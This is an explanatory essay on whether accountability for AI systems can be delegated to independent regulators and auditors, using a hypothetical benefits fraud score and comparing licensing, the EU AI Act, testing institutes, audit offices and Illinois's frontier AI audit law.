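# Delegating accountability for AI systems to an independent regulator: what audits and transparency rules can and cannot do

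## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an AI system?

Public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a job interview, who receives benefits, where the police patrol, how long a convicted person stays in prison and which posts a social network shows first. Often one organisation builds the system (the developer) and another uses it on other people (the deployer). Outsiders seldom know how such a system works, and the deployer may not know either. This is largely true of the large general-purpose models behind chatbots too. One proposed remedy is an independent body that checks AI systems, or what their makers disclose about them, against the public's values. Supporters say this would make AI accountable, but how far it could do so depends on what accountability consists of.

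The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they owned, and accountability long meant subjects reporting to a ruler. Now citizens expect the authorities to answer to them. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who tells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted a definition narrow enough to determine whether a given official or agency was accountable. Scholars of AI have adopted his definition almost unchanged.

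### An actor, a forum and three stages

For Bovens, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation that has to answer, and the forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, an inspector or a journalist. First, the actor informs the forum about its conduct and, especially where something has gone wrong, explains and justifies it. The forum can then ask questions about both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

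Much of what is called accountability does not meet Bovens's definition. A company that publishes a report on its AI principles addresses nobody in particular, chooses what to include, and gives no one the right to ask about what it left out. Consulting the public before a system is deployed does not qualify either, because it happens before the conduct that someone would have to justify.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the third stage belongs in the definition. Some consider reporting and debate sufficient. Bovens keeps the third stage, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if never imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions". Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people their money back, and bad publicity can end a career without any fine. The consequences also don't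 have to come from the forum that did the questioning. A national audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

An accountability process can work well at one stage and fail at the next. Papadopoulos, in *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance*, points out that detailed reporting may lead to little debate and no threat of sanctions, and that forums with large formal powers can be "paper tigers" when they lack the will or ability to use them. The press, by contrast, has no formal power to punish but can ruin a reputation.

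Bovens lists five kinds of forum that a public body may face: political (voters, parliament, a minister), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, regulators), professional (such as a disciplinary tribunal) and social (interest groups, clients, citizens). They ask for different information and judge by different standards. According to Papadopoulos, a political forum can have standing for two reasons. It may have delegated the power that the actor is using, as a parliament does to a minister, or it may be affected by the decision, though people who say that a policy harmed them may have to prove it.

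This needs little adjustment for AI. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies the three stages to algorithms in the public sector. In that paper, the actors who must answer for the software are still human: the companies that supply it, the managers who buy it and the officials who use it.

Accountability is easily confused with four related ideas. Responsibility concerns who acted or decided, and so who deserves praise or blame, and a person can feel it even if nobody asks them to explain their actions. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, which a company can meet without explaining anything. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "transparency" to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. Explainability concerns whether a person can understand how the system works and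 reaches its results.

Someone can be responsible without being accountable, and the reverse is also true. In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) give strict liability as a case where someone has to answer without being morally at fault. They also argue that being accountable only to oneself is not being accountable at all. By that standard, many corporate pledges do not create accountability. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can call an actor to account. A developer can have the virtue without being subject to any such mechanism.

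### Why outsiders cannot see in

Each later stage of accountability depends on the first, which often fails with AI systems because they are opaque. Busuioc's analysis points to three sources of opacity, which call for different remedies.

One obstacle to holding someone accountable for an AI system is deliberate secrecy. Companies treat their models as trade secrets, even when a government is the customer. American courts have used a tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, although its maker has not published the source code. Journalists at ProPublica who suspected racial bias had to test for it by comparing the tool's scores with what defendants later did.

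Another obstacle is lack of expertise. A judge who receives a risk score, or a benefits officer who receives a fraud score, is a specialist in law or welfare and cannot assess the data and assumptions behind the score. Publishing the code would not help either of them much.

The last is the complexity of the model. A neural network learns from data which features of a case to use, and it may combine thousands of them through millions of numerical weights. These features may not correspond to anything a person would recognise, so the network's engineers may be unable to say why it produced a given result. Researchers have written programs that explain such a model by imitating it with a simpler one, but the imitation is approximate. In 2025, Verma and colleagues still counted this problem among the main technical barriers to auditing.

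A disclosure order removes secrecy only for whoever receives the disclosure. If a developer must open its files to a regulator, a person who was refused a loan knows no more than before. Recipients also need the expertise to use what is disclosed. Idaho requires the makers of pretrial risk tools to open them to public inspection, but an analysis in Lawfare found few signs that the civil society groups that might use the law have the resources to do so. Money can fix that by paying for training or specialists, and this is probably the best practical argument for pooling expertise in one public body.

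Complexity is harder to overcome. The surest way to avoid it is to choose a simpler model at the start, which may sacrifice less accuracy than vendors suggest. Busuioc cites research in which models with two or three features predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did with 137. Once an agency has bought a complex model, requiring disclosure won't make it simpler. The remaining option is to test how the model behaves without understanding how it works internally, which is a large part of what auditors do.

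### Internal, commissioned and third-party audits

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by who engages them. An internal auditor belongs to the audited organisation, the auditee. A commissioned auditor (which they call "external") is an outside firm that the auditee hires, usually under a contract that sets the scope of the work. A third-party auditor is an outsider whom the auditee did not hire, such as a regulator, a newspaper or a non-profit group.

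Other writers use the labels differently, which can mislead readers. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design AI audits, uses the terms first-, second- and third-party audit. It warns that some people call a paid consultant's work "third party" even though the payment may disqualify it as external oversight, and it notes that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms. Cen and Alur class those auditors as external, while the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes the same audits as third-party. The label is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows who chose the auditor, who paid, and who may read the result.

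HireVue, which sells AI for hiring, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the scope of their work. According to the German Marshall Fund, anyone who wanted to read the result on HireVue's website had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Even an honest commissioned audit can fail to hold a company accountable. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the final report was scathing. The auditors called some of the company's decisions on posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them. The auditors had gathered information and passed judgement, but nobody had the power to impose a consequence.

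### A fraud score and a lost benefit

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency buys a fraud score from a software vendor, which trained its model on old fraud files and treats it as a trade secret. The agency receives only a thin user manual and a number from 0 to 100 for each claimant. Its policy tells caseworkers to review anyone who scores above 80. One claimant scores 84. Her caseworker, who has thirty other files to review that day, finds nothing that plainly contradicts the score and stops her payments. The letter to the claimant mentions "irregularities" but not the score.

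In this country, the courts can review agency decisions, a minister answers to parliament for the agency, and a regulator has powers over public bodies but not their suppliers. The table shows the stage at which each accountability relationship fails.

| Forum | Caseworker | Agency | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Questioning: admits on the phone to a high score, cannot say what produced it | Information: the letter omits the score | Never starts: the vendor owes her no account |
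| Court | Questioning: can describe the file, not the model | Questioning: cannot explain the score, though the judge can still restore her payments | Information: the vendor pleads trade secrecy |
| Parliament | Never starts: the minister speaks for the staff | Judgement: the minister quotes the vendor's accuracy figure and members let the matter drop | Information: the vendor declines to attend |
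| Regulator | Never starts: it investigates organisations, not their staff | Information: the agency has only the manual to hand over | Never starts: the regulator has no power over suppliers |

Blaming the caseworker is the easiest option and the least useful. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) discusses a personnel officer in the same position, who relies on software that ranks job applicants. She gives her reasons truthfully, but no sensible listener should accept them, because the software is unsuited to the job and she does not know it. Punishing her would not bring anyone closer to an explanation. Her managers chose the training, the targets and the tool. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it.

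Busuioc holds that public bodies have a duty to give reasons for their decisions and cannot outsource that duty, so an agency that answers only "the computer flagged her" is admitting that it failed to meet it. A judge who agrees will restore the claimant's payments. The agency has then faced a consequence without explaining its decision. Nobody has learned whether the score is any good, and the agency goes on using it to flag other people.

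The vendor knows the most about the system but answers to the fewest forums. Loi and Spielkamp say this gives the public answerability only in form, since it can question the administrator but not the company whose choices shaped the decision. The vendor also answers to a forum missing from the table, its customer the agency, which can ask questions and cancel the contract. But an agency that has just defended the score in court and in parliament has little reason to look for faults in it.

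### The proposal in three parts

The obvious remedy is to make the vendor accountable to the regulator. People who call for independent oversight of AI have something like this in mind. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, written after a public quarrel between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, calls for an independent layer between corporate self-regulation and state enforcement. Such proposals usually combine three things that a government could adopt separately.

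An independent body might be a complete forum, with power to demand information, ask questions and impose penalties, or it might hold only some of those powers. Loi and Spielkamp describe an auditor with a right to ask certain questions and receive truthful answers, while another body, such as a court, has the power to punish a refusal or a lie. The question of delegation is which stages an independent body can take over from courts, parliaments and citizens.

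An audit can also check what the vendor discloses. If a vendor states that its score is right 92 per cent of the time, the regulator cannot tell from the statement alone whether that is true. To find out, somebody must run the model on cases with known outcomes, or compare past scores with what investigators later established. Busuioc warns that without independent testing, public bodies depend on vendors to report their own malfunctions, even though vendors stand to lose money and reputation by doing so.

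The remaining part is the standard of judgment, public values, which are the rights, principles and goals that a community holds its institutions to, such as fairness, privacy and due process. An auditor needs something more definite than the word "fairness". Suppose that 100 of the agency's 10,000 claimants are cheating, and that caseworkers always follow the score. With the threshold at 80, the agency catches 60 of the cheats and stops the payments of 240 honest people. With the threshold at 90, it catches 40 and stops the payments of 60 honest people, and the claimant who scored 84 keeps her money. Busuioc calls setting such balances a political act, and notes that no score can satisfy every definition of fairness because some are mathematically incompatible. An auditor can measure the results of both thresholds exactly, but has no basis for preferring one unless somebody with the authority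 to choose has already decided how many wrongly stopped payments are acceptable.

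## Which parts of accountability can be handed to a regulator?

Suppose parliament gives the regulator in the benefits case power over software vendors. The regulator can then demand the vendor's files, test the fraud score and fine the vendor for misleading the agency. This helps the claimant whose payments stopped, because someone can finally make the vendor answer. But the regulator may never look at her file, so whether the vendor has accounted for the score's effect on her depends on how much of accountability others can carry out on her behalf.

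A government that sets up such a regulator delegates the work of the forum, which is to demand answers, ask questions and pass judgment. The vendor and the agency still have the duty to answer, and they cannot pass it to an auditor, just as a taxpayer who hires an accountant still owes the tax.

### The case for an expert forum

With its threshold at 80, the agency stops payments to 240 honest people. Each of them would need a lawyer, a statistician and access to the model to find out whether the score is sound, and they would all be testing the same software. For most of them, this would cost more than the payments in dispute. A regulator can test the software once, before anyone complains. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, use financial auditing as their model and call for government-mandated audits of AI by professional auditors.

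Leaving the job to citizens can even make officials behave worse. In *Over-Accountability*, Gersen and Stephenson (2014) examine cases in which citizens who reason well but lack information reward officials for bad decisions. The fraud score could easily produce such a case. If voters hear only that the agency stopped 300 payments on suspicion of fraud, a minister who keeps the threshold low looks tough on fraud. An expert forum would know that 240 of the 300 payments were for honest claimants. Still, this is mainly an argument for having experts collect the information, since voters who knew about the 240 might judge the minister well themselves.

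The argument also assumes that the regulator has the expertise. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, think that both legislatures and regulators lack the specialised technical knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements for AI. Legislators' lack of expertise also does not by itself explain why the experts should be independent. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, points out that politicians write very detailed tax laws, and that parliamentary committees routinely hire consultants when they need them.

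Majone, a political scientist, gives a different reason for independence, which is that it makes a government's promises credible. Elected governments have little incentive to pursue policies whose benefits come after the next election, and they cannot stop their successors from reversing what they do. People who know this will not rely on their promises. His main example is public utilities. A water company that has laid its pipes cannot take them elsewhere, so politicians may be tempted to force its prices below cost. A company that expects this will not lay the pipes. According to some economic historians, this is why nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922 to take price-setting away from the cities.

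In AI, the public may need a promise that policy will stay in place more than investors do. A government that has announced strict testing might relax it when a large developer threatens to move abroad. A regulator that does not depend on the government's favour could keep the testing strict.

Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, observes that politicians normally delegate to people who share their goals, but that delegating to gain credibility requires the opposite. The agent must not be prone to the same changes of mind, and the politicians must be unable to influence its decisions. Some evidence suggests that governments act on this logic. Elgie and McMenamin (2005) found that the independence of France's administrative authorities varied with the need for a credible commitment in markets the state was opening up, and with the policy's complexity.

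Majone's argument has a more serious limit when applied to AI, because a government can commit itself only to a policy it already has. If parliament has decided how many honest people a fraud score may harm, an independent regulator can protect that decision from the next minister, but otherwise the regulator ends up making the decision itself. Majone also records a less flattering explanation for delegation, that legislators use it to avoid blame. A minister can deflect blame by saying that the regulator approved the score, even if the arrangement does nothing for claimants.

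### What delegation can lose

Supporters and opponents of delegation often disagree about who has the right to an answer. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe two models. In the "delegation" model, people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it, while in the "participation" model they answer to those their actions affect. World Bank officials consider themselves accountable, and are right under the first model, because they answer to their superiors and ultimately to member states. Their critics are right under the second model to call the Bank unaccountable, because it does not answer to the poor people who live with its policies.

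The delegation model fits well when a regulator supervises a benefits agency, since parliament gave both bodies their powers, but much less well when it supervises a private developer. Nobody entrusted a social network with power over what people read, so the people affected have the strongest claim to an answer. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, holds that people harmed by AI decisions have a right to an explanation and to a way of seeking a remedy. The certificate a regulator issues to a company does not provide either of these to the people harmed.

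The best reply is that most of these people could not hold a large company to account anyway. Rubenstein's *Accountability in an unequal world* argues that because weak actors cannot punish strong ones, they need a second-best arrangement, which Rubenstein calls surrogate accountability. It provides some of the benefits of standard accountability but is usually inferior to it. That seems a fair description of a regulator acting for benefit claimants. The regulator may well be the best forum they can get, but they would still be better off with some power of their own.

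Companies can also use approval to deflect criticism. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The German Marshall Fund reports that Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against its services during the same period, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so a good result may reveal little about whether the company obeyed the law. Even if the result gives no protection in court, the company can cite it in response to complaints, including complaints about things the assessor never examined.

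Kak and Myers West (2023), in *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, argue that audits may entrench the power of technology companies and call for "moving beyond audits". Their organisation, the AI Now Institute, credits audits by outsiders with galvanising campaigns against harmful systems, but also notes that policymakers' interest has created a fast-growing business in selling audits. Even an honest audit can help the company, because an auditor who checks whether a fraud score is accurate enough assumes that the agency should be scoring people. This objection applies more strongly to audits than to regulators, because Parliament can give a regulator the power to refuse permission, while an auditor can usually only report.

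Finally, a regulator must itself answer to somebody. Majone discusses the burdens of selecting and monitoring such a body, but he thinks the greatest drawback may be that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an unelected institution but not their legitimacy. He would still let them delegate, but would have them require the regulator to give reasons, let courts review its decisions, and set a public procedure for overruling it. In Germany, the economics minister can authorise a merger that the Cartel Office has blocked, but must first obtain the opinion of a separate Monopoly Commission. The interference is public, and ministers rarely attempt it.

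How much the lost legitimacy matters depends partly on what one expects of democracy. According to *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation*, unelected bodies fit poorly with a view of democracy centred on elections and much better with one centred on checks against the abuse of power.

### Imperfect delegation and indirect accountability

Loi and Spielkamp use "delegation" to mean handing tasks to a machine, rather than handing accountability to a regulator. In the ideal case, a person sets the goals, the machine carries out subordinate tasks, and the person understands how relying on the machine affects her own beliefs. She then remains fully responsible for the result. Delegation can fall short of this ideal in three ways. Responsibility may be spread across an organisation, as when a personnel officer uses software her managers chose. People may accept a system that serves someone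 else's goals because they have no good alternative, as when a woman joins a social network to keep up with her friends although its designers built it to maximise her time on the screen. Or they may accept such a system out of ignorance.

Loi and Spielkamp illustrate ignorance with a man who has unwittingly joined an experiment on a dating app. The app pairs him with the woman it rates as his worst possible match, and she turns out to suit him. He would have rejected her if he had understood what the app was doing, so he benefited without being in control. In their political version, a vendor's chief executive builds fairer principles into a public agency's software than the government asked for. The community gains, but it is no longer governing itself. They call this a benign form of technocracy.

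A parliament could also delegate imperfectly to the people at its AI regulator, if it cannot follow what they do but is content because the results seem good.

Loi and Spielkamp nevertheless think the public can hold an agency accountable through other institutions. In direct accountability, the agency discloses information to the public, and citizens check it themselves. In indirect accountability, legislators delegate the checking to auditors who have a legal right to information, and citizens exercise control through this chain of institutions. In the 16 official guidelines they examined, Loi and Spielkamp found little awareness that the two arrangements depend on different rights.

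Whether expert auditing can replace public disclosure depends on why accountability is valuable. If it matters only because it makes agencies behave better, experts can replace disclosure when they achieve this more reliably. But if citizens have a right to control those who govern them, they keep that right even when few of them use it and nothing improves. Loi and Spielkamp accept that auditing can satisfy this right if it has a basis in democratic law and the auditors answer to the public. This is persuasive for citizens in general, but the claimant who lost her payments has a further complaint as the person harmed, and her vote in parliamentary elections does not settle it.

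Novelli and colleagues set three conditions that help to distinguish a working chain of accountability from a nominal one. The first is authority recognition: the actor must accept that the forum has a right to an answer, or its reporting is voluntary. Second, the actor must be open to questioning from outside. Third, the forum's monitoring must limit the actor's power to act as it chooses. A regulator with statutory powers can meet all three. A consultant hired by the vendor meets the first only while the contract lasts, and will struggle to meet the others if the vendor can choose the questions and withhold the report.

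Statutory powers may still not be enough without shared norms for judging conduct. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) treats accountability as a social practice made up of actors, forums, shared norms, sanctions and the repeated act of calling people to account. After a bridge collapses, investigators can ask whether the designer specified the right beam and whether the builder installed it properly, because engineering has norms for both. Johnson finds few comparable norms for choosing training data or for deciding when a model is accurate enough to use, and Parliament cannot create them as quickly as it can create a regulator.

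Johnson also explains how such norms arise. When a citizens' group demands to know what a company's factory is releasing into the water, and the company replies that it has no legal duty to say, the demand may help establish that the company should disclose it. If people leave AI entirely to a regulator, they may stop making the demands that lead to new duties.

### Testing the stages one at a time

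Governments can choose to delegate only part of accountability. Novelli and colleagues observe that policymakers often pursue some of its goals and leave the rest to other bodies.

A regulator can take over almost all of the work of **collecting information**. The score's error rate is the same whoever measures it, and a regulator with access to the model can measure it better than a claimant can. But the claimant must still receive notice of her own case, which the agency's letter about "irregularities" did not give.

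**Questioning** can be shared with a regulator but not handed over entirely, because different forums want to know different things. The regulator will ask how often the score is wrong across 10,000 claimants. A claimant wants to know why it was wrong about her, for example whether the agency confused her with someone else. A member of parliament may ask why the agency bought the software. If only the regulator has the right to ask, nobody will ask the questions its staff don't think of.

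A regulator can do only some of the **judging**. It can decide whether the score stays within a stated limit on errors. Someone who will read a claimant's file and hear her side, usually a court or tribunal, must decide whether the agency treated her lawfully, and voters must decide whether the policy was worth having. People will not defer to a new regulator simply because the law authorises it to judge. Verma and colleagues describe auditors' professionalism, their independence and institutions' trust in them as things that auditors and others build together over time.

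**Sanctioning** can easily be handed to a regulator if the state gives it the legal power, because a fine costs the vendor the same whoever imposes it. But a regulator cannot vote a minister out or boycott a product on the public's behalf. It can only publish its findings and leave the public to act.

A regulator should not **choose the standard**, at least where values conflict. Lechterman thinks accountability is a way to check whether people have complied with principles that others have already settled, and that it cannot supply those principles. Majone generally supports independent agencies but thinks elected politicians should settle conflicts of value, such as whether to adopt an environmental measure that would eliminate many jobs. The benefits agency's choice between thresholds of 80 and 90 involves such a conflict.

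Regulators will inevitably settle some details, such as how often to test and how large a sample to use. These details can't be cleanly separated from substantive decisions, because a choice that seems technical, such as which claimants to compare when testing for bias, can decide the result.

*Guarding the guards* describes a counterexample from world politics, "pluralist accountability", in which third parties set human rights standards for international organisations, review their conduct and impose sanctions. This suggests that outsiders can handle every part of accountability where its traditional forms have failed. But it is a weak reason to let them displace a legislature that could decide and has not done so. A regulator can still act in the meantime because, as Lechterman allows, accountability can expose flagrant wrongdoing before people agree on finer standards. For example, a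 vendor that invents its accuracy figure is in the wrong wherever the threshold is set.

A regulator can take over only part of **giving redress**. Parliament can empower it to order repayment, perhaps for all 240 people at once, which would be far quicker than 240 lawsuits. The agency still owes the claimants the money and the explanation, and a fine that goes to the treasury does not compensate them. Claimants also need to be able to go to a court or tribunal without going through the regulator, because a regulator with a small staff has to choose its cases and may not choose theirs.

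## What kinds of independent oversight body exist or have been proposed?

Several kinds of body could hold the vendor of the fraud score accountable, and they differ most in what they can do after finding a fault. A licensing agency can keep a system off the market, and an ordinary regulator can fine its maker. State testing institutes and public audit offices can usually only report what they find. Recent American laws and bills rely on a newer model, in which developers pay state-approved private auditors to check their systems.

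### A licence before release

The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, proposed a similar agency for software in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that lawsuits alone will not control the harm from complex algorithms because, like the harm from drugs, it is hard to predict and trace. His agency would sort algorithms by how well people can predict and explain them, and would write standards for testing them. Most algorithms would face light rules such as disclosure, and only the most dangerous would need approval before sale.

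A licence is attractive mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. Secrecy then works against the company, whereas it would help if the regulator had to prove the product unsafe. With a licence requirement, the vendor of the fraud score could not sell it to any agency until the vendor had run it on old cases and shown how many honest people it flagged.

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI oversight modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He proposes, in an essay quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), that a qualified third party test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release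 of a model that failed.

A framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay describes the evaluator's job. The evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, would see unredacted risk reports and use the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review stating where it disagreed with the developer's assessment. Anthropic also suggested public or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. Two years earlier, Anthropic had expected testing to become compulsory in some form, but thought it was not yet obvious what the standards should be.

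A licensing agency needs tests reliable enough to justify refusing a product, and these may not exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know, and hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system. A drug trial tests one substance against one disease, but a general-purpose model has no short list of uses to test, so the agency would sometimes block a safe model and sometimes approve a dangerous one. Approval also costs money, which a company like Anthropic can afford more easily than a new rival, although requiring licenses only above a high computing threshold would exempt the smallest developers.

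### Existing authorities under one law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets common rules but leaves most enforcement to authorities chosen by the member states rather than to a single licensing agency. These are often bodies that already supervise product safety, banking or data protection. The authorities can demand a developer's documents and training data, ask for the source code if other checks are not enough, and order a system off the market. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models. It can question them and evaluate their models, either itself or through outside experts. The Commission can fine these companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

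The Act also uses notified bodies, which are mostly private organisations that a national authority has approved to check products before sale. The developer chooses one and pays it. Notified bodies examine only AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, and some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric traits. For the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit and welfare benefits, the developer assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies.

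The fraud score would fall into this group because a public authority uses it to decide whether to withdraw benefits. The vendor would have to document its training data, test the score's accuracy and make it possible for a person to oversee the system. The vendor itself would then declare that it had met these requirements. A national authority could check the declaration later if it had a reason to pick this vendor.

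None of these duties applies to the vendor yet. The Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine the makers of those models in August 2026. Most of the high-risk rules were also due to start in August 2026, but amendments that the EU passed that year, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The amendments also made the AI Office responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Until December 2027, a European claimant with a score of 84 has to rely on older law, such as data protection rules.

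### Bodies that examine and report

Government testing institutes examine AI models directly. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute is part of a government department and tests frontier models, sometimes before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Both have depended largely on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models, and neither can fine a developer.

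Such an institute may collect better information than any other public body, because it employs people who know how to test a model, and a developer may show more to engineers who can't punish it. But the developer can stop cooperating. The institute also has no legal standard to apply. It can report that a model helps a beginner plan a cyberattack, but somebody else has to decide whether that is acceptable. These institutes concentrate on frontier models, so they are unlikely to examine a fraud-scoring system.

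A public audit office could examine the AI systems that government agencies use. These offices have examined government spending for generations. The treasury pays them and they report to parliament, so neither the agency nor the vendor chooses its auditor. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. Six failed to meet basic requirements, which exposed the government to risks such as bias and data leaks. An audit office can also audit a regulator, as New York's state comptroller did with the city department that enforces a law on hiring software.

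In the benefits case, the audit office could inspect the agency's files, ask why it set the threshold at 80 and tell parliament that 240 honest people had lost their payments. It might get no further with the vendor than the regulator did, unless the contract or a law gave it access to suppliers. It would have no say over the many systems that only private companies use, and it could not make parliament act on its report.

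### Private auditors approved by the state

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments have the expertise to write technical rules for AI, so they propose "regulatory markets", in which licensed private organisations do it instead. The government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate and show how their methods would achieve that result. Developers must then hire a licensed regulator of their choice and follow its rules. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients do not achieve the required result.

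Supporters of private verifiers hope that competition will produce better and cheaper ways of checking AI. Fathom, an organisation that sponsored California's bill on private verifiers, makes the same case for a federal version. It argues that a law should not fix one method of testing in place, and that the government should be able to revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field".

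Competition could just as easily produce lenient regulators, since many developers would rather hire one that asks for little. The scheme therefore depends on the government noticing leniency. If parliament allowed the fraud score no more than 60 wrongly stopped payments for every 10,000 claimants, an official could count them and strike off a private regulator that had approved a score with 240. But American lawmakers have applied the idea mainly to catastrophic risk, where the government can't check in this way without waiting for a catastrophe to happen.

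The table sets this model beside the other four.

| Model | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Criterion | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | Government | Treasury, or fees from applicants | Whatever the agency requires before approval | Safety standard in law or agency rules | Refusing or withdrawing approval |
| Existing authorities (EU AI Act) | Member states; the Commission for the AI Office | Public budgets; developers pay notified bodies | Documents and data, sometimes source code | The Act's requirements and technical standards | Fines, removal from the market |
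| State testing institute | Government department | Treasury | Mostly what developers agree to | The institute's own tests | None; it can publish |
| Public audit office | Usually parliament or the head of state | Treasury | Public bodies' records; suppliers only if law or contract allows | Legality, value for money, published audit standards | None; it reports to parliament |
| State-approved private auditors | Government approves, developer chooses | Usually the developer | What the statute or contract grants | A result set by government, or compliance with a law | Adverse report; government may punish the developer or strike off the auditor |

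No American law yet both requires AI audits and has the government approve the auditors. Illinois will require frontier developers to have audits, but it does not approve the auditors. California will approve auditors, but the two laws it passed for this purpose do not require anyone to hire one. A bill in Congress would do both.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its audit duty covers only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on which the legislature partly modelled it, the Act deals with catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to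 the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. The Act does not cover a company that sells fraud scores to benefits agencies.

The Act's duties take effect in stages. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. The duty to publish a safety framework starts on 1 January 2028. The audit duty starts on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) divides the dates in the same way. Other law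 firms give a single effective date, and they differ because the duties are staggered. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Cooley gives the date as 1 January 2028.

The developer hires and pays the auditor each year, but the payment may not depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have shown that it is competent and must employ or hire people who understand the safety of frontier models. It may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

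The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks and describe any material departure from it, with the reasons and any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have the power to do their jobs. The lead auditor signs the report, which must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain what they read and how they reached their findings.

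This report goes first to the developer that paid for it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. If state officials ask for the report, the developer must give them access, but again with redactions. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider with a clear right under the Act to read everything. However, the legislature exempted unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so it presumably expected officials to obtain some of them.

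If a developer skips the audit, publishes false statements about its risks or breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenues of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The penalties apply to developers, not auditors. A bad audit report does not stop a release, and the Act gives people who are harmed no new right to sue.

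The larger weakness is that the Act lets developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. It requires them to describe how they set the thresholds and what they do when a model crosses one. A developer that faithfully follows a lax framework could therefore pass, just as companies have passed privacy assessments that measured them against their own goals. Cooley still sees the audit as a real change, because companies would have to show that their safety processes work as well as document them. It also warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policy and practice, which for the public would be one of the best reasons to have them.

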